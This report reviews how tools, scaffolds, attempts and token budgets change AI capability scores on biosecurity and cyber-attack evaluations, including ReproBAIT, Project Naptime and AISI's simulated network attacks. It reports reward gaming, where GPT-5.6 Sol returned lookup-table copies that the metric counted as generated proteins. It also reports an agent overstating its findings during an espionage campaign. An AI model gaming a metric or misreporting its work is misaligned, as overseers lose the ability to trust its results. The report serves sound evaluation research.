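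The median expert was also easy to beat on fragment design. The published mean, standard error and percentiles imply that seven of the twelve experts scored zero, four scored 0.75 and one scored 1, so any agent that scored above zero would have beaten the median.

These zeros probably reflect programming skill more than biological skill. Liu and colleagues write that an expert would normally design fragments by hand or with a dedicated program, and that making everyone write Python may have held the experts back. The experts also worked from an earlier prompt with more hints, while the researchers had revised the agents' prompts several times to improve performance. SecureBio's summary of the work, *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, suggests that the dual-use problem may be the most relevant measure, because it depends more on biological creativity and the experts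 were most competitive on it.

The agents were weakest on that problem too. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the need for novel bioinformatics reasoning, since the other two tasks use methods that are easy to find in the literature. Web search cannot retrieve a method that nobody has published. But the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in the test were among those that refused, so the scores may understate what the strongest models could do.

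In a laboratory check, o4-mini-high wrote robot scripts, and a person ran them and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly.

### Finding data and operating other people's software

The benchmark gives agents the DNA sequence they need for fragment design. In a related DNA design task from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), models had to find the sequences themselves, with access to web search and bioinformatics software. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, they could retrieve the right sequences from online databases even when the instructions did not name them. They still struggled to complete the whole design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

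AISI writes that AI assistance might cut this kind of design work from weeks to days. It attributes the saving mainly to agents' ability to retrieve information from several sources, combine it and operate specialised software. This explanation is reasonable, but AISI does not report a comparable run without tools, so better models may account for some of the progress. The estimate is for people working with AI, since the models could not reliably finish the job alone.

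RAND's *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier stage, choosing a specialised biological tool and starting to operate it. Seven models, each using a simple scaffold with web browsing, had to identify which tool suited a given purpose. Many scored about 80% when the question simply described a function, but all did worse when they had to work out the function from a realistic research scenario.

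The researchers then asked the agents to operate two tools, one for prediction and one for protein design. They tested the agents with the simple scaffold and with Cursor CLI, a commercial coding agent. The agents could often complete the tasks, but most did not do so consistently, and their success depended on the protein. Many failures came from mishandled data or trouble working without supervision.

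Lee and colleagues also varied how much biological detail the prompt contained, to imitate users with different levels of knowledge. More detail did not reliably help, and on one task many models seemed to do worse with it. The researchers think this is because the extra detail did not address the agents' mistakes. A user who knows biology but cannot follow the agent's data processing may therefore have little to contribute at this stage.

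### ReproBAIT: rebuilding a biological AI tool

An agent can only run a tool it has access to, and some developers keep their tool's code private, for commercial reasons or because someone might misuse it, but still publish a paper about how it works. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AISI and SecureBio, tested whether a coding agent could rebuild a tool from such a paper.

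The study used three tools of increasing complexity. The simplest is a closed-source program for designing molecules, left unnamed because of commercial sensitivity. The second, ProteinMPNN, proposes a protein sequence that should fold into a given shape. The third, RFdiffusion3, generates protein structures. Both protein tools are public. The agents had to reproduce only one function of each tool.

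Each agent received training data and either the paper's abstract or the full paper. It then had 12 hours and one graphics processor to design, write and train a replacement. It could install software packages but otherwise had no internet access. Four models, all in the same simple scaffold, each made three attempts per tool and condition, for 72 attempts in total. A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, refused the task.

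The success measure, called reproduction fidelity, is:

Fidelity = (score of the agent's tool ÷ score of the released tool) × 100%

For ProteinMPNN, for example, the score is the share of positions where the proposed sequence matches the natural one. The agents could measure their progress during the run, but the final test used data they had never seen. The table gives mean fidelity with the abstract, then with the full paper.

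| Model | Molecule design | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101.6%, 100.7% | 101.0%, 109.5% | 19.6%, 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.8%, 99.5% | 82.1%, 90.5% | 101.1%, 99.6% (lookup) |
| Kimi K3 | 100.7%, 99.2% | 87.1%, 92.0% | 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100.5%, 99.9% | 67.9%, 76.7% | 2.1%, 18.2% |

Agents matched or nearly matched the molecule design tool in every condition. This was the easiest target, because the original already scored 97.5% and the measure was the share of generated molecules that were chemically valid, which can include useless ones. A score above 100% does not necessarily mean that an agent built a better tool, because the agent optimised one number while the original developers also had other goals.

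ProteinMPNN's official training code reached 89% when the researchers ran it under the same 12-hour limit. Claude Opus 5 did better than that with only the abstract. Each attempt on this tool cost an average of $19 for the model and processor combined.

In all six attempts to build RFdiffusion3, GPT-5.6 Sol returned copies of known protein structures from a lookup table instead of training a model to generate new ones. Between 86% and 98% of its outputs were nearly identical to structures in a public database. It appeared to have succeeded because the main score could not distinguish a generated structure from a copied one. The researchers found the copying by comparing the outputs with known proteins.

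Claude Opus 5 trained models, and its two best attempts reached about 60%. However, almost all of their outputs contained only one of the two common structural elements of proteins, which may have made the test easier to pass. Muthupandiyan and colleagues do not count any attempt as a clear success. The official code scored zero after 12 hours on the same processor, so the limit may have been too tight. Failure here is weak evidence of what an agent could do with a week and more computation.

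The choice of scaffold made almost no difference for the strongest models. In shorter runs on ProteinMPNN, the scores of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol changed by at most 1.6 points when they used their developers' own coding agents. Kimi K3 did much worse in Claude Code, probably because its tool calls failed. Each combination of model and scaffold had only one attempt, so small differences mean little.

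### What an abstract-only test can hide

If agents need only an abstract, keeping the rest of a paper private would protect very little. Giving agents the full paper raised average fidelity on ProteinMPNN from 84.5% to 92.2%. It made no useful difference to the molecule design results, which were already near the maximum. The RFdiffusion3 results varied too much to tell whether it helped.

But an agent that receives only the abstract may know the rest from its training data. ProteinMPNN's paper and code have been public since 2022, and many people have copied and adapted the code. The researchers had another model check the agents' transcripts for details that were not in the supplied material. It flagged 17 of 24 attempts on ProteinMPNN, four of 24 on RFdiffusion3 and three of 24 on the molecule design tool. These counts are rough because the checking model was weaker than the models it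 checked.

The results for ProteinMPNN may therefore overstate how well an agent could rebuild a tool it had never encountered. The closed-source tool is better evidence, because its code is not public and there were few signs of recall, but it is also the simplest of the three and has the least demanding measure. None of the tools has both of the features that matter most for security, high complexity and code that was never public.

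### Restricting access to tools

Biosecurity groups have proposed controlling who can use the riskiest biological tools. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with checks on users' identity and purpose. These controls work only if people who fail the checks cannot get an equivalent tool elsewhere.

Muthupandiyan and colleagues conclude that withholding code "does not by itself assure control over access" to what a tool can do. They say it is still unclear how developers should respond, and call for more work on controlling data to reduce misuse.

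The experiment makes data control look promising but does not test it. Every agent received suitable training data, so the results show what agents can do once they have it. A condition in which agents had to find or collect the data themselves would show how much of an obstacle getting it is. For ProteinMPNN the obstacle would be small, because the training data is public.

Another AISI study, announced on 26 October 2026, suggests a limit to data controls. AISI tested removing hazardous data from the training of open-weight protein models, which anyone can download and modify. It found that this was effective but might not last if someone trained the model further. Presumably, a person who obtained the missing data could put back much of what the developers had left out.

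### From an agent's score to a person's gain

An agent's ability to complete a task on its own does not show that it gives anyone uplift, because uplift depends on what the person could have done without it. Someone who wants ProteinMPNN can download it, so an agent that rebuilds it adds nothing. An agent that rebuilds a closed tool could add a great deal for someone who could not have built it.

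For fragment design, Liu and colleagues compared agents with experts who had to write Python, but a person with ordinary internet access can use an existing design program. If that program can design the fragments adequately, the agent's uplift on this step is small, even though the agent outscored the experts.

When an agent succeeds, its user needs less skill because she no longer has to run and correct the code. The novices who attempted this benchmark's coding tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study could already program, so those results might understate how much an agent would help people who cannot.

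A simple calculation shows how this affects a larger project. Let *h* be a person's chance of completing the computer work without the agent, *a* her chance if she delegates it, and *r* her chance of completing everything else. If the steps are independent and the agent does not help with the rest:

Uplift = (*a* − *h*) × *r*

Suppose a hypothetical agent completes the computer work in a project 90% of the time. A novice who would succeed at that work 5% of the time alone gains 85 percentage points, and an expert who would succeed 60% of the time gains 30. If the novice has a 10% chance of completing the rest of the project and the expert has a 50% chance, the agent raises their chances of finishing the whole project by 8.5 and 15 points, respectively. The agent makes up for more of the novice's missing skill, but the expert gains more overall because she is more likely to turn the result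 into a finished project.

The value of *a* is usually lower than the agent's benchmark score, because someone working on their own problem also has to define the goal, set up the software and find the inputs.

### Materials, laboratory work and judgement

The usual reply is that computer work is only part of a biological project. The person still needs materials, a laboratory and the ability to work in it. The low success rates in Active Site's trial show how much that ability can matter, even when someone else supplies the equipment. SecureBio acknowledges that many barriers lie outside its own benchmark's tests and that the results do not show that AI has definitively made bioweapons easier to develop.

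The reply is strong for now, but laboratory work is not a fixed barrier. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with help from a model in AISI's internal studies. AISI also found that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure, compared with people using the internet alone. Transformer describes this odds ratio as "almost five times more likely", which exaggerates the gain unless success was rare. With this figure, AISI does not give the success rates or say which tools the models had.

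Judging the output may be the hardest part to delegate to an agent. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at RFdiffusion3 had the highest scores and cost less than $5 each, so a user who looked only at those numbers would have picked the lookup table. Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best of three attempts because a real user would keep the best one, but that user needs a reliable way to recognise it. In ReproBAIT, the researchers provided the measure and then checked whether the scores were misleading. Someone designing a new protein may have to make it in a laboratory to find out whether the agent's design works.

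## The same cyber tests with and without tools

The evidence of what tools add is better in cyber security than in biology. Many cyber tests have an answer that a computer can check, such as whether a program crashes, so researchers can easily repeat a test under new conditions. In June 2024, a team at Google did this with tests that Meta had published two months earlier.

Meta's tests were part of *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt and colleagues, 2024), a suite for measuring the security risks of language models. Models had to find and trigger flaws in small programs that Meta generated. Each model received the whole source code in one prompt and had to reply with only the input that would trigger the flaw. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program or revise a wrong answer. No model did very well, and Meta concluded that models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence "in their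 present states".

### Google's rerun with tools

Glazunov and Brand (2024), from Google's flaw-finding team Project Zero, thought the format made the tasks "unrealistically difficult", since human researchers find software flaws by forming a guess, testing it and trying again. They therefore reran two groups of the tests, buffer overflow and advanced memory corruption, in a scaffold named Project Naptime.

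Naptime gave the model a code browser, a Python environment, a debugger for watching the program run, and a tool for submitting a solution or giving up. The scaffold automatically checked whether the solution worked. The model could make up to 20 separate attempts at each task, with up to 16 steps per attempt.

Glazunov and Brand reported that this raised scores by "up to 20x". On a scale from 0 to 1, the best buffer overflow score rose from 0.05 to 1.00, and the best memory corruption score from 0.24 to 0.76.

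### Separating the tools from the extra attempts

The "20x" figure compares Meta's published score for a single attempt with a Naptime score for repeated attempts, so it combines the effect of Naptime with the effect of more attempts. Glazunov and Brand also ran Meta's original prompt up to 20 times and reported Naptime's score on a single attempt, so the two effects can be separated.

| Test and model | Prompt only, 1 attempt | Prompt only, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
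|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |
| Buffer overflow, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Memory corruption (revised), GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption (revised), Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

On the buffer overflow tests, the scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.69 with one attempt. Twenty attempts without the scaffold raised it by only 0.18, and the solutions found this way all earned partial credit.

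The size of the improvement depends on which scores are compared. With one attempt per test, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose about 35-fold, from 0.02 to 0.71. With 20 attempts per test, it rose fivefold, from 0.20 to 1.00. The 35-fold figure is very sensitive to small changes in the baseline because the baseline is so close to zero. Google got 0.02 when it repeated the test, but Meta had published 0.05. With Meta's score as the baseline, the increase would be 14-fold.

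In the memory corruption tests, by contrast, Naptime helped substantially only when combined with extra attempts. With one attempt, it raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.06 and lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 0.05. Extra attempts without Naptime added about as little. Together, they raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.29 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 0.31. This is probably because a model answering the same prompt again tends to make similar guesses, while one that can test its guesses may take a different approach each time. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses within one attempt, but found this very inefficient, so they relied on separate attempts.

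Some of the reported gain in memory corruption came from changes to the test. Google added AddressSanitizer, a program that makes memory errors easier to detect, and this alone raised GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score from 0.16 to 0.32 without giving the model any tools. The researchers also found that some tasks had an unintended easy solution, and removing it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's best score from 0.76 to 0.55. The table uses the revised tests and includes AddressSanitizer in every memory corruption score, so neither change affects the comparisons above.

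Even a comparison at equal numbers of attempts does not isolate the effect of the tools, because Naptime also let the model reason in writing and take several steps. Some of the gain might have appeared in a plain chat that allowed reasoning. The instructions also affected scores. Meta's prompt did not mention that the model had to exploit a flaw in the program. When Google added a sentence saying so, the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on the buffer overflow tests rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

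Tools did not help every model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing on buffer overflow, perhaps because of the same missing instruction. Glazunov and Brand also found that smaller models struggled to request code, write a script, run the program and report the result without making a mistake. A test with tools therefore also measures how well a model can use them.

### Meta's verdict a month later

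In July 2024, Meta published the next version of its suite. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 3 405B beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22% or 23% (the paper gives both figures) at exploiting flaws in small programs, but judged in its summary table that models "still don't provide dramatic uplift".

In the table's limitations column, the researchers note that they again used a single prompt without examples and did not explore more complex agent designs, retrieval or tools. They cite Naptime as evidence that tools and scaffolding improve the results, and they planned to try both later. In their list of main findings, they omit these limitations and say only that Llama 3's performance was not a breakthrough.

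"Uplift" is also a loose term for what this test measured, because the test had no human participants and no comparison arm. It measured what a model could do alone in one reply, so it is weak evidence about how much an attacker would gain from the same model with a debugger.

The verdict may still have been right about real attacks in 2024. Glazunov and Brand thought models had to improve substantially before they could make a meaningful difference to security researchers' daily work. In their tests, every program contained a flaw that could be reached in a known way, whereas much of a researcher's job is deciding where to look in a large system. Naptime's scores show that Meta's test understated what models could do with small programs, but not that models could find flaws in large ones.

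Meta did give Llama 3 tools in another test, a simulated ransomware operation. The model ran commands on one computer to attack another. In 85 runs, it found open services efficiently but failed every time it tried to exploit a flaw, so being able to run commands was not enough for this model in this simple scaffold. Wan and colleagues had not tried advanced prompting, and they warned that skilled users who added retrieval or a better agent framework might get better results.

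### Meta's trial of hacking assistance

Wan and colleagues also ran a human uplift study with 62 Meta employees. Half were experts in offensive security, and half had technical backgrounds but were not security experts. Each person spent an hour on a hacking exercise with search engines allowed but no language model, then an hour on a different exercise of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B.

With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the exercise and were about nine minutes faster per phase. Experts completed 6% fewer phases and were under two minutes faster. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice finished all the phases of either exercise. Individual results varied so much that, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, the trial could detect only large effects, so a real gain of 22% for novices could easily have gone undetected.

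The design also makes it hard to attribute the gain to the model. Everyone did the exercise without the model first, so practice may have improved their second result. But some people had less time in the second hour because the session ran into their meetings, and some were reluctant to interrupt the model's long answers. Reversing the order for half of the participants would have separated the effect of practice from that of the model.

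Participants in the cyber trial used Llama 3 through a chatbot interface. Wan and colleagues do not mention web search or the ability to run commands, so the trial was probably chat-only. Meta gave Llama 3 search, document retrieval and code execution in the biology trial it published the same month. "No significant uplift" from Llama 3 therefore refers to quite different systems in cyber and biology.

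Meta ran two tests of attacks on networks, one with a person using a chatbot and one with an agent working alone. Neither covered a person directing an agent, which could give more uplift than either result suggests. An expert in the chatbot trial complained that the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but bad at identifying specific exploits to try. That weakness might matter less if an agent could try several exploits and report what happened.

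### An espionage campaign that used an agent

Real attackers have since used agents. In November 2025, Anthropic described a campaign by GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few key decisions. It reported that Claude sometimes overstated what it had found, so the operators had to check its claims. The account comes from the company that sells the product, and nobody knows how the group would have done without it, so it does not measure uplift. But it shows that at least one serious attacker used a model in a way that a chat-only test would not have covered.

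### The AI Security Institute's simulated network attack

Since 2023, AISI has also moved its cyber tests from chat questions to hacking exercises with tools, and then to "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

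Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. For three successes out of ten, a 95% interval runs from about 11% to 60%, and for six it runs from about 31% to 83%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap this large in either direction could still appear about a quarter of the time. A second range, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, gives better evidence that the newer version had improved. The newer version finished it in three of ten attempts, and no model had finished it before.

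AISI gave the agent standard security software and a simple scaffold that alternates between reasoning and acting. When the agent's history grew too long for its context, the scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary. AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) adds that the agent received feedback on whether it had finished the task, but not on partial progress.

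The agent also started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and lost nothing for actions that would have set off alarms. These conditions affect the result in different directions:

| Condition | The Last Ones | Likely effect on the score, compared with a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Access to the network already gained | Raises it |
| Defenders | None, with no penalty for raising alarms | Raises it |
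| Token budget | Up to 100 million per attempt | Lowers it if the attacker can spend more |
| Scaffold | Simple and general | Lowers it if the attacker builds a better one |
| Safeguards | Not stated in either announcement | Unknown |

AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended and vulnerable company systems once someone has given it access. It does not claim that the model could attack well-defended ones. AISI did not compare people with and without the agent, so the finding is only about the agent's own ability. Someone who could not get into a network might gain little from an agent that is good at the later steps.

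AISI did not run a chat-only version of the range. Such a test would be of little use, because a model that cannot send commands to the network would complete no steps.

### What a larger token budget changed

Cyber tests now usually include tools, so whether a model had them no longer explains much of the difference between two scores. The token budget can matter more. AISI's budget counts everything the model reads and writes, including its reasoning. An agent uses up the budget quickly because it rereads much of its history at every step.

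AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that none of the tested models could finish The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens would have reported that all the models failed, even with the same models, tools and network. Mythos Preview was still improving at the 100-million-token limit in the April test, so its score there is not its maximum.

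The same thing happens on shorter exercises. For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular gave models larger token budgets than usual. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so later gains cost much more than early ones. Even so, with the 50-million limit, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, which would hardly deter a serious attacker.

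Larger budgets helped older models less. AISI explains that earlier agents often lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly cost more without succeeding more often. But Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with 20 attempts on the memory corruption tests apparently rose from 0.60 to 0.76 when Glazunov and Brand let it take 32 steps instead of 16. Since newer models gain more from long runs, tests that use a limit that was adequate in 2024 may now greatly understate what a model can do.

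AISI also measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. For the best recent models, raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from about two hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest exercise in the suite takes a human 12 hours. In May, AISI wrote that success rates without the lower cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. More tokens clearly helped, though. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest exercises on every attempt with the 2.5-million cap, and all six without it.

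AISI keeps the low cap so that it can compare models over time. This is reasonable for tracking progress, although even the trend depends on the budget. Across the past year's models, AISI found that the time horizon grew about 60% more steeply with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The larger budget is better for assessing what a well-funded attacker could do with a model.

A larger token budget can raise scores even without tools. When McFadyen and colleagues tested models without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens, with repeated submissions allowed, increased scores by 12 percentage points on average. A chat-only score can therefore also be too low because the model ran out of tokens. But on a set of difficult medical conversations, a much larger budget added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most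 when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. If so, a small budget would lower scores more on a test of biological software than on a test of biological knowledge.

### One long attempt or many short ones

Evaluators can spend the same number of tokens on one long attempt or several short ones, and the choice can decide the result. One attempt at The Last Ones range with 100 million tokens costs about as much as ten attempts with 10 million each. But no model finished the range with fewer than 30 million tokens, so all ten short attempts would have failed.

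Short attempts work better when a task needs a lucky idea than when it needs a long chain of work. McFadyen and colleagues estimated that dividing the full budget among ten attempts, and counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, would raise the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. The same change would raise the average score on Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a computer terminal, only from 66% to 72%. The newest models generally gained least from restarting, and a few did worse.

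Results also depend on how evaluators count repeated attempts. An agent that finishes a task 30% of the time will almost always finish at least once in ten independent attempts. A developer that reports the average success rate will publish about 30%, while one that counts any success as a pass will probably report that the agent can complete the task.

The relevant figure depends on the consequences of failure. Someone looking for a flaw in a program can download a copy, test it hundreds of times and keep the one result that works. A crash confirms success, so they don't need the skill to recognise a good answer. Naptime's score for 20 attempts is a fair guide to that kind of work. Someone attacking a live network may get only one attempt, because a failure can alert the defenders, who may then block the way in. The average success rate is a better guide to that person's chances, but even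 that is too high if it comes from a cyber range without defenders.

Feedback also changes how much additional attempts help. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but by only nine points when it did not. In many cyber tasks, the target provides this feedback, so giving it to the model in a test is realistic. It is less realistic for a biological design that nobody can check without laboratory work.

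### The conditions that accounts leave out

Developers and evaluators often omit these settings. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of benchmark results, including system cards, papers and leaderboards. Of these, 69% gave no token budget, 56% did not state the number of independent attempts at each task, and 46% did not state how many answers the model could submit per attempt. The benchmarks covered coding, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge, so the shares for cyber tests may differ. But a reader who sees only a score and the word "agent" often cannot tell whether the agent failed because it lacked the ability or because it reached a limit set by the evaluator.

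News reports can also misstate the test conditions. Digital Today, a South Korean outlet, wrote that AISI's range simulates real network environments "and defenses", although the range had no active defenders. It reported that GPT-5.5 had finished in two of ten attempts, while AISI's May announcement gave three of ten without explaining the change. The Decoder, by contrast, reported that the range had no defenders, no security monitoring and no consequences for setting off alarms. Without that information, someone responsible for a well-monitored network could easily misjudge what the success rate means for them.

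Even AISI's otherwise detailed announcements omit the state of the safeguards. Readers cannot tell whether the tested models refuse less than the public products, or whether some failures were refusals. AISI could settle this by adding one line on which filters were active and how often the model refused.

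## One model in different scaffolds

The cyber tests often changed the tools, instructions and number of attempts at the same time. On ordinary tasks, such as upgrading software, editing documents and answering questions about scientific papers, researchers have run the same model in different scaffolds and published the details. In the comparisons below, the effect of changing the scaffold ranged from a loss of 31 percentage points to a gain of 63.

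*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent design, attributes an agent's performance to the model and scaffold together. Two scaffolds with the same tools can differ in what the model sees, what it remembers and whether anything checks its work.

### METR's 2024 study of GPT-4

METR proposed that evaluators add a safety margin to their results, in case later training or a better scaffold made the model more capable. In 2024, it tried to estimate how large that margin should be.

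It tested versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 195 tasks, including solving programming puzzles, fixing broken servers, making estimates and answering science questions that the agent could research online. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

METR's simplest scaffold let the model run Python and shell commands. The next version used OpenAI's format for calling tools. A third added browsing, file editing, image reading and tools for structured reasoning. In the last version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a second model, trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, picked the best.

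With METR's simplest scaffold, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded at 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 release, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded at 30%. METR's improvements to the scaffold raised this to 38%, but the gain was not statistically significant. Two open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

The 8 points in this study are what a more elaborate scaffold added to a basic one, including the effect of the extra computation used to propose and rate eight actions at a time. They don't measure how much tools add, because even the simplest agent could run code and METR did not test a chat-only condition.

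OpenAI's 25 points may be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two trying to get good results from the raw model. METR also chose tasks that it expected to separate these agents, which may have inflated both gains. But it could train the models only through OpenAI's public service, and it did not focus on dangerous tasks, where developers may have left more room for improvement. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it competently to act as an agent, though more recent results give less reason to rely on that conclusion.

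### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive, game-like environments that people can solve. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, ran GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds and published both results on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness for like-for-like comparisons because it is neutral between developers, so the lower score is the right one for ranking Astra against other companies' models. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for managing the model's context, and the higher score is a better guide to what Astra can do with software that suits it. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which is true only of the higher score.

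A 37-point gap from context management is plausible because an agent exploring an unfamiliar environment collects a lot of text, and models get less reliable as their context fills up. *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) measured separately how much several remedies for this problem help. Its agents did office tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from emails and course pages, with about 128,000 tokens of material to look through.

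GPT-5.2 completed 38.7% of the tasks in a plain loop of reasoning and acting, and 44.0% when it also had a tool for saving notes. It scored highest, at 49.3%, when it could write a program that called the other tools and returned only the final result. The model could reach the same information in all three conditions, but the program kept long intermediate results out of the model's context.

These gains are smaller than Astra's on ARC-AGI-3 and come from quite different tasks, but they make it plausible that context management explains much of Astra's gain. Two overall scores are not enough to tell which of OpenAI's features mattered.

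### Agents that lack instructions

An agent can also fail because nobody has told it how to operate the software. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in imitation versions of Gmail, Slack, and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. It has 20 tasks that measure success and 24 that check whether an agent does something harmful, such as sending confidential figures to an outsider.

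All six models ran in OpenClaw, an agent scaffold that works with models from any developer. The researchers could add text with instructions for operating each service and ten general rules for the agent. They call these additions "scaffolding", so their "unscaffolded" agents still had a loop and a terminal, unlike chat-only models.

| Model in OpenClaw | Success, without → with both additions | Unsafe actions, without → with both additions |
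|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% → 63% | 0% → 23% |
| GLM-5 | 3% → 60% | 0% → 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% → 58% | 4% → 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% → 56% | 0% → 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% → 53% | 0% → 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0% → 39% | 0% → 23% |

Without the additions, between 39% and 65% of the runs ended within three steps. Agents without the service instructions also produced over a thousand errors by calling commands that did not exist. An evaluator who saw only these runs might have reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could not manage an inbox, when it mostly lacked instructions for using the service.

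The coding agents that developers build for their own models supply some of this information by default. Without the additions, GPT-5.4 succeeded at 30% of the tasks in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 1% in OpenClaw. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at 17% in Claude Code and none in OpenClaw. With the additions, the choice of scaffold mattered much less, and success rates in the developers' scaffolds were within 6 percentage points of those in OpenClaw.

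Li and colleagues refined the additions on the same tasks they used for the test, so they regard the gains as an upper bound on what new tasks would show. The estimates are also rough because there were only 20 success tasks, and the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 42% to 82%. New tasks would probably show smaller gains, but an agent that does not know the commands will struggle with those too.

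### Do stronger models depend less on the scaffold?

A stronger model might need less help from its scaffold, since it can work out an awkward command format or keep to a plan without reminders. If so, the choice of scaffold should matter less as models improve.

*ROADMAPBENCH* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. In each of its 115 tasks, an agent has to add the features that turned one version of a real program into the next, which typically meant changing about 3,700 lines of code. The team, from the company UniPat AI, Peking University and other institutions, ran 11 models in two existing scaffolds, OpenHands and Terminus 2. The table shows eight of the models, and its last column gives the change in a score that awards partial credit.

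| Model | Tasks solved in OpenHands | Tasks solved in Terminus 2 | Change in points | Change in partial credit, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.1% | 38.3% | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32.2% | 31.3% | −0.9 | +3.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.3% | 10.4% | −7.9 | −9.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 18.3% | 20.9% | +2.6 | +5.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.8% | 15.7% | +0.9 | −2.3 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 12.2% | 16.5% | +4.3 | +8.4 |
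| MiniMax-M2.7 | 10.4% | 4.3% | −6.1 | −5.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9.6% | 10.4% | +0.8 | −4.6 |

Xu and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4.6's score changed by 0.9 points between scaffolds, while weaker models' scores changed by 3 to 10. Their own results show changes of 0.8 to 7.9 points for the weaker models. Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-397B changed as little as Claude Opus 4.6, though they solved less than half as many tasks. On average, the nine weaker models still changed more than the two Claude models, by 3.6 points compared with 0.9.

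The pattern is weak because each model had only one attempt per task in each scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6's 0.9-point difference is a single task (37 solved instead of 36), and two runs in the same scaffold could easily differ by more. With partial credit, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.9 points higher in Terminus 2, a larger change than Kimi K2.6 showed. A repeat might find that the strong models are more sensitive to the scaffold than they looked, or that some of the weaker ones are less sensitive.

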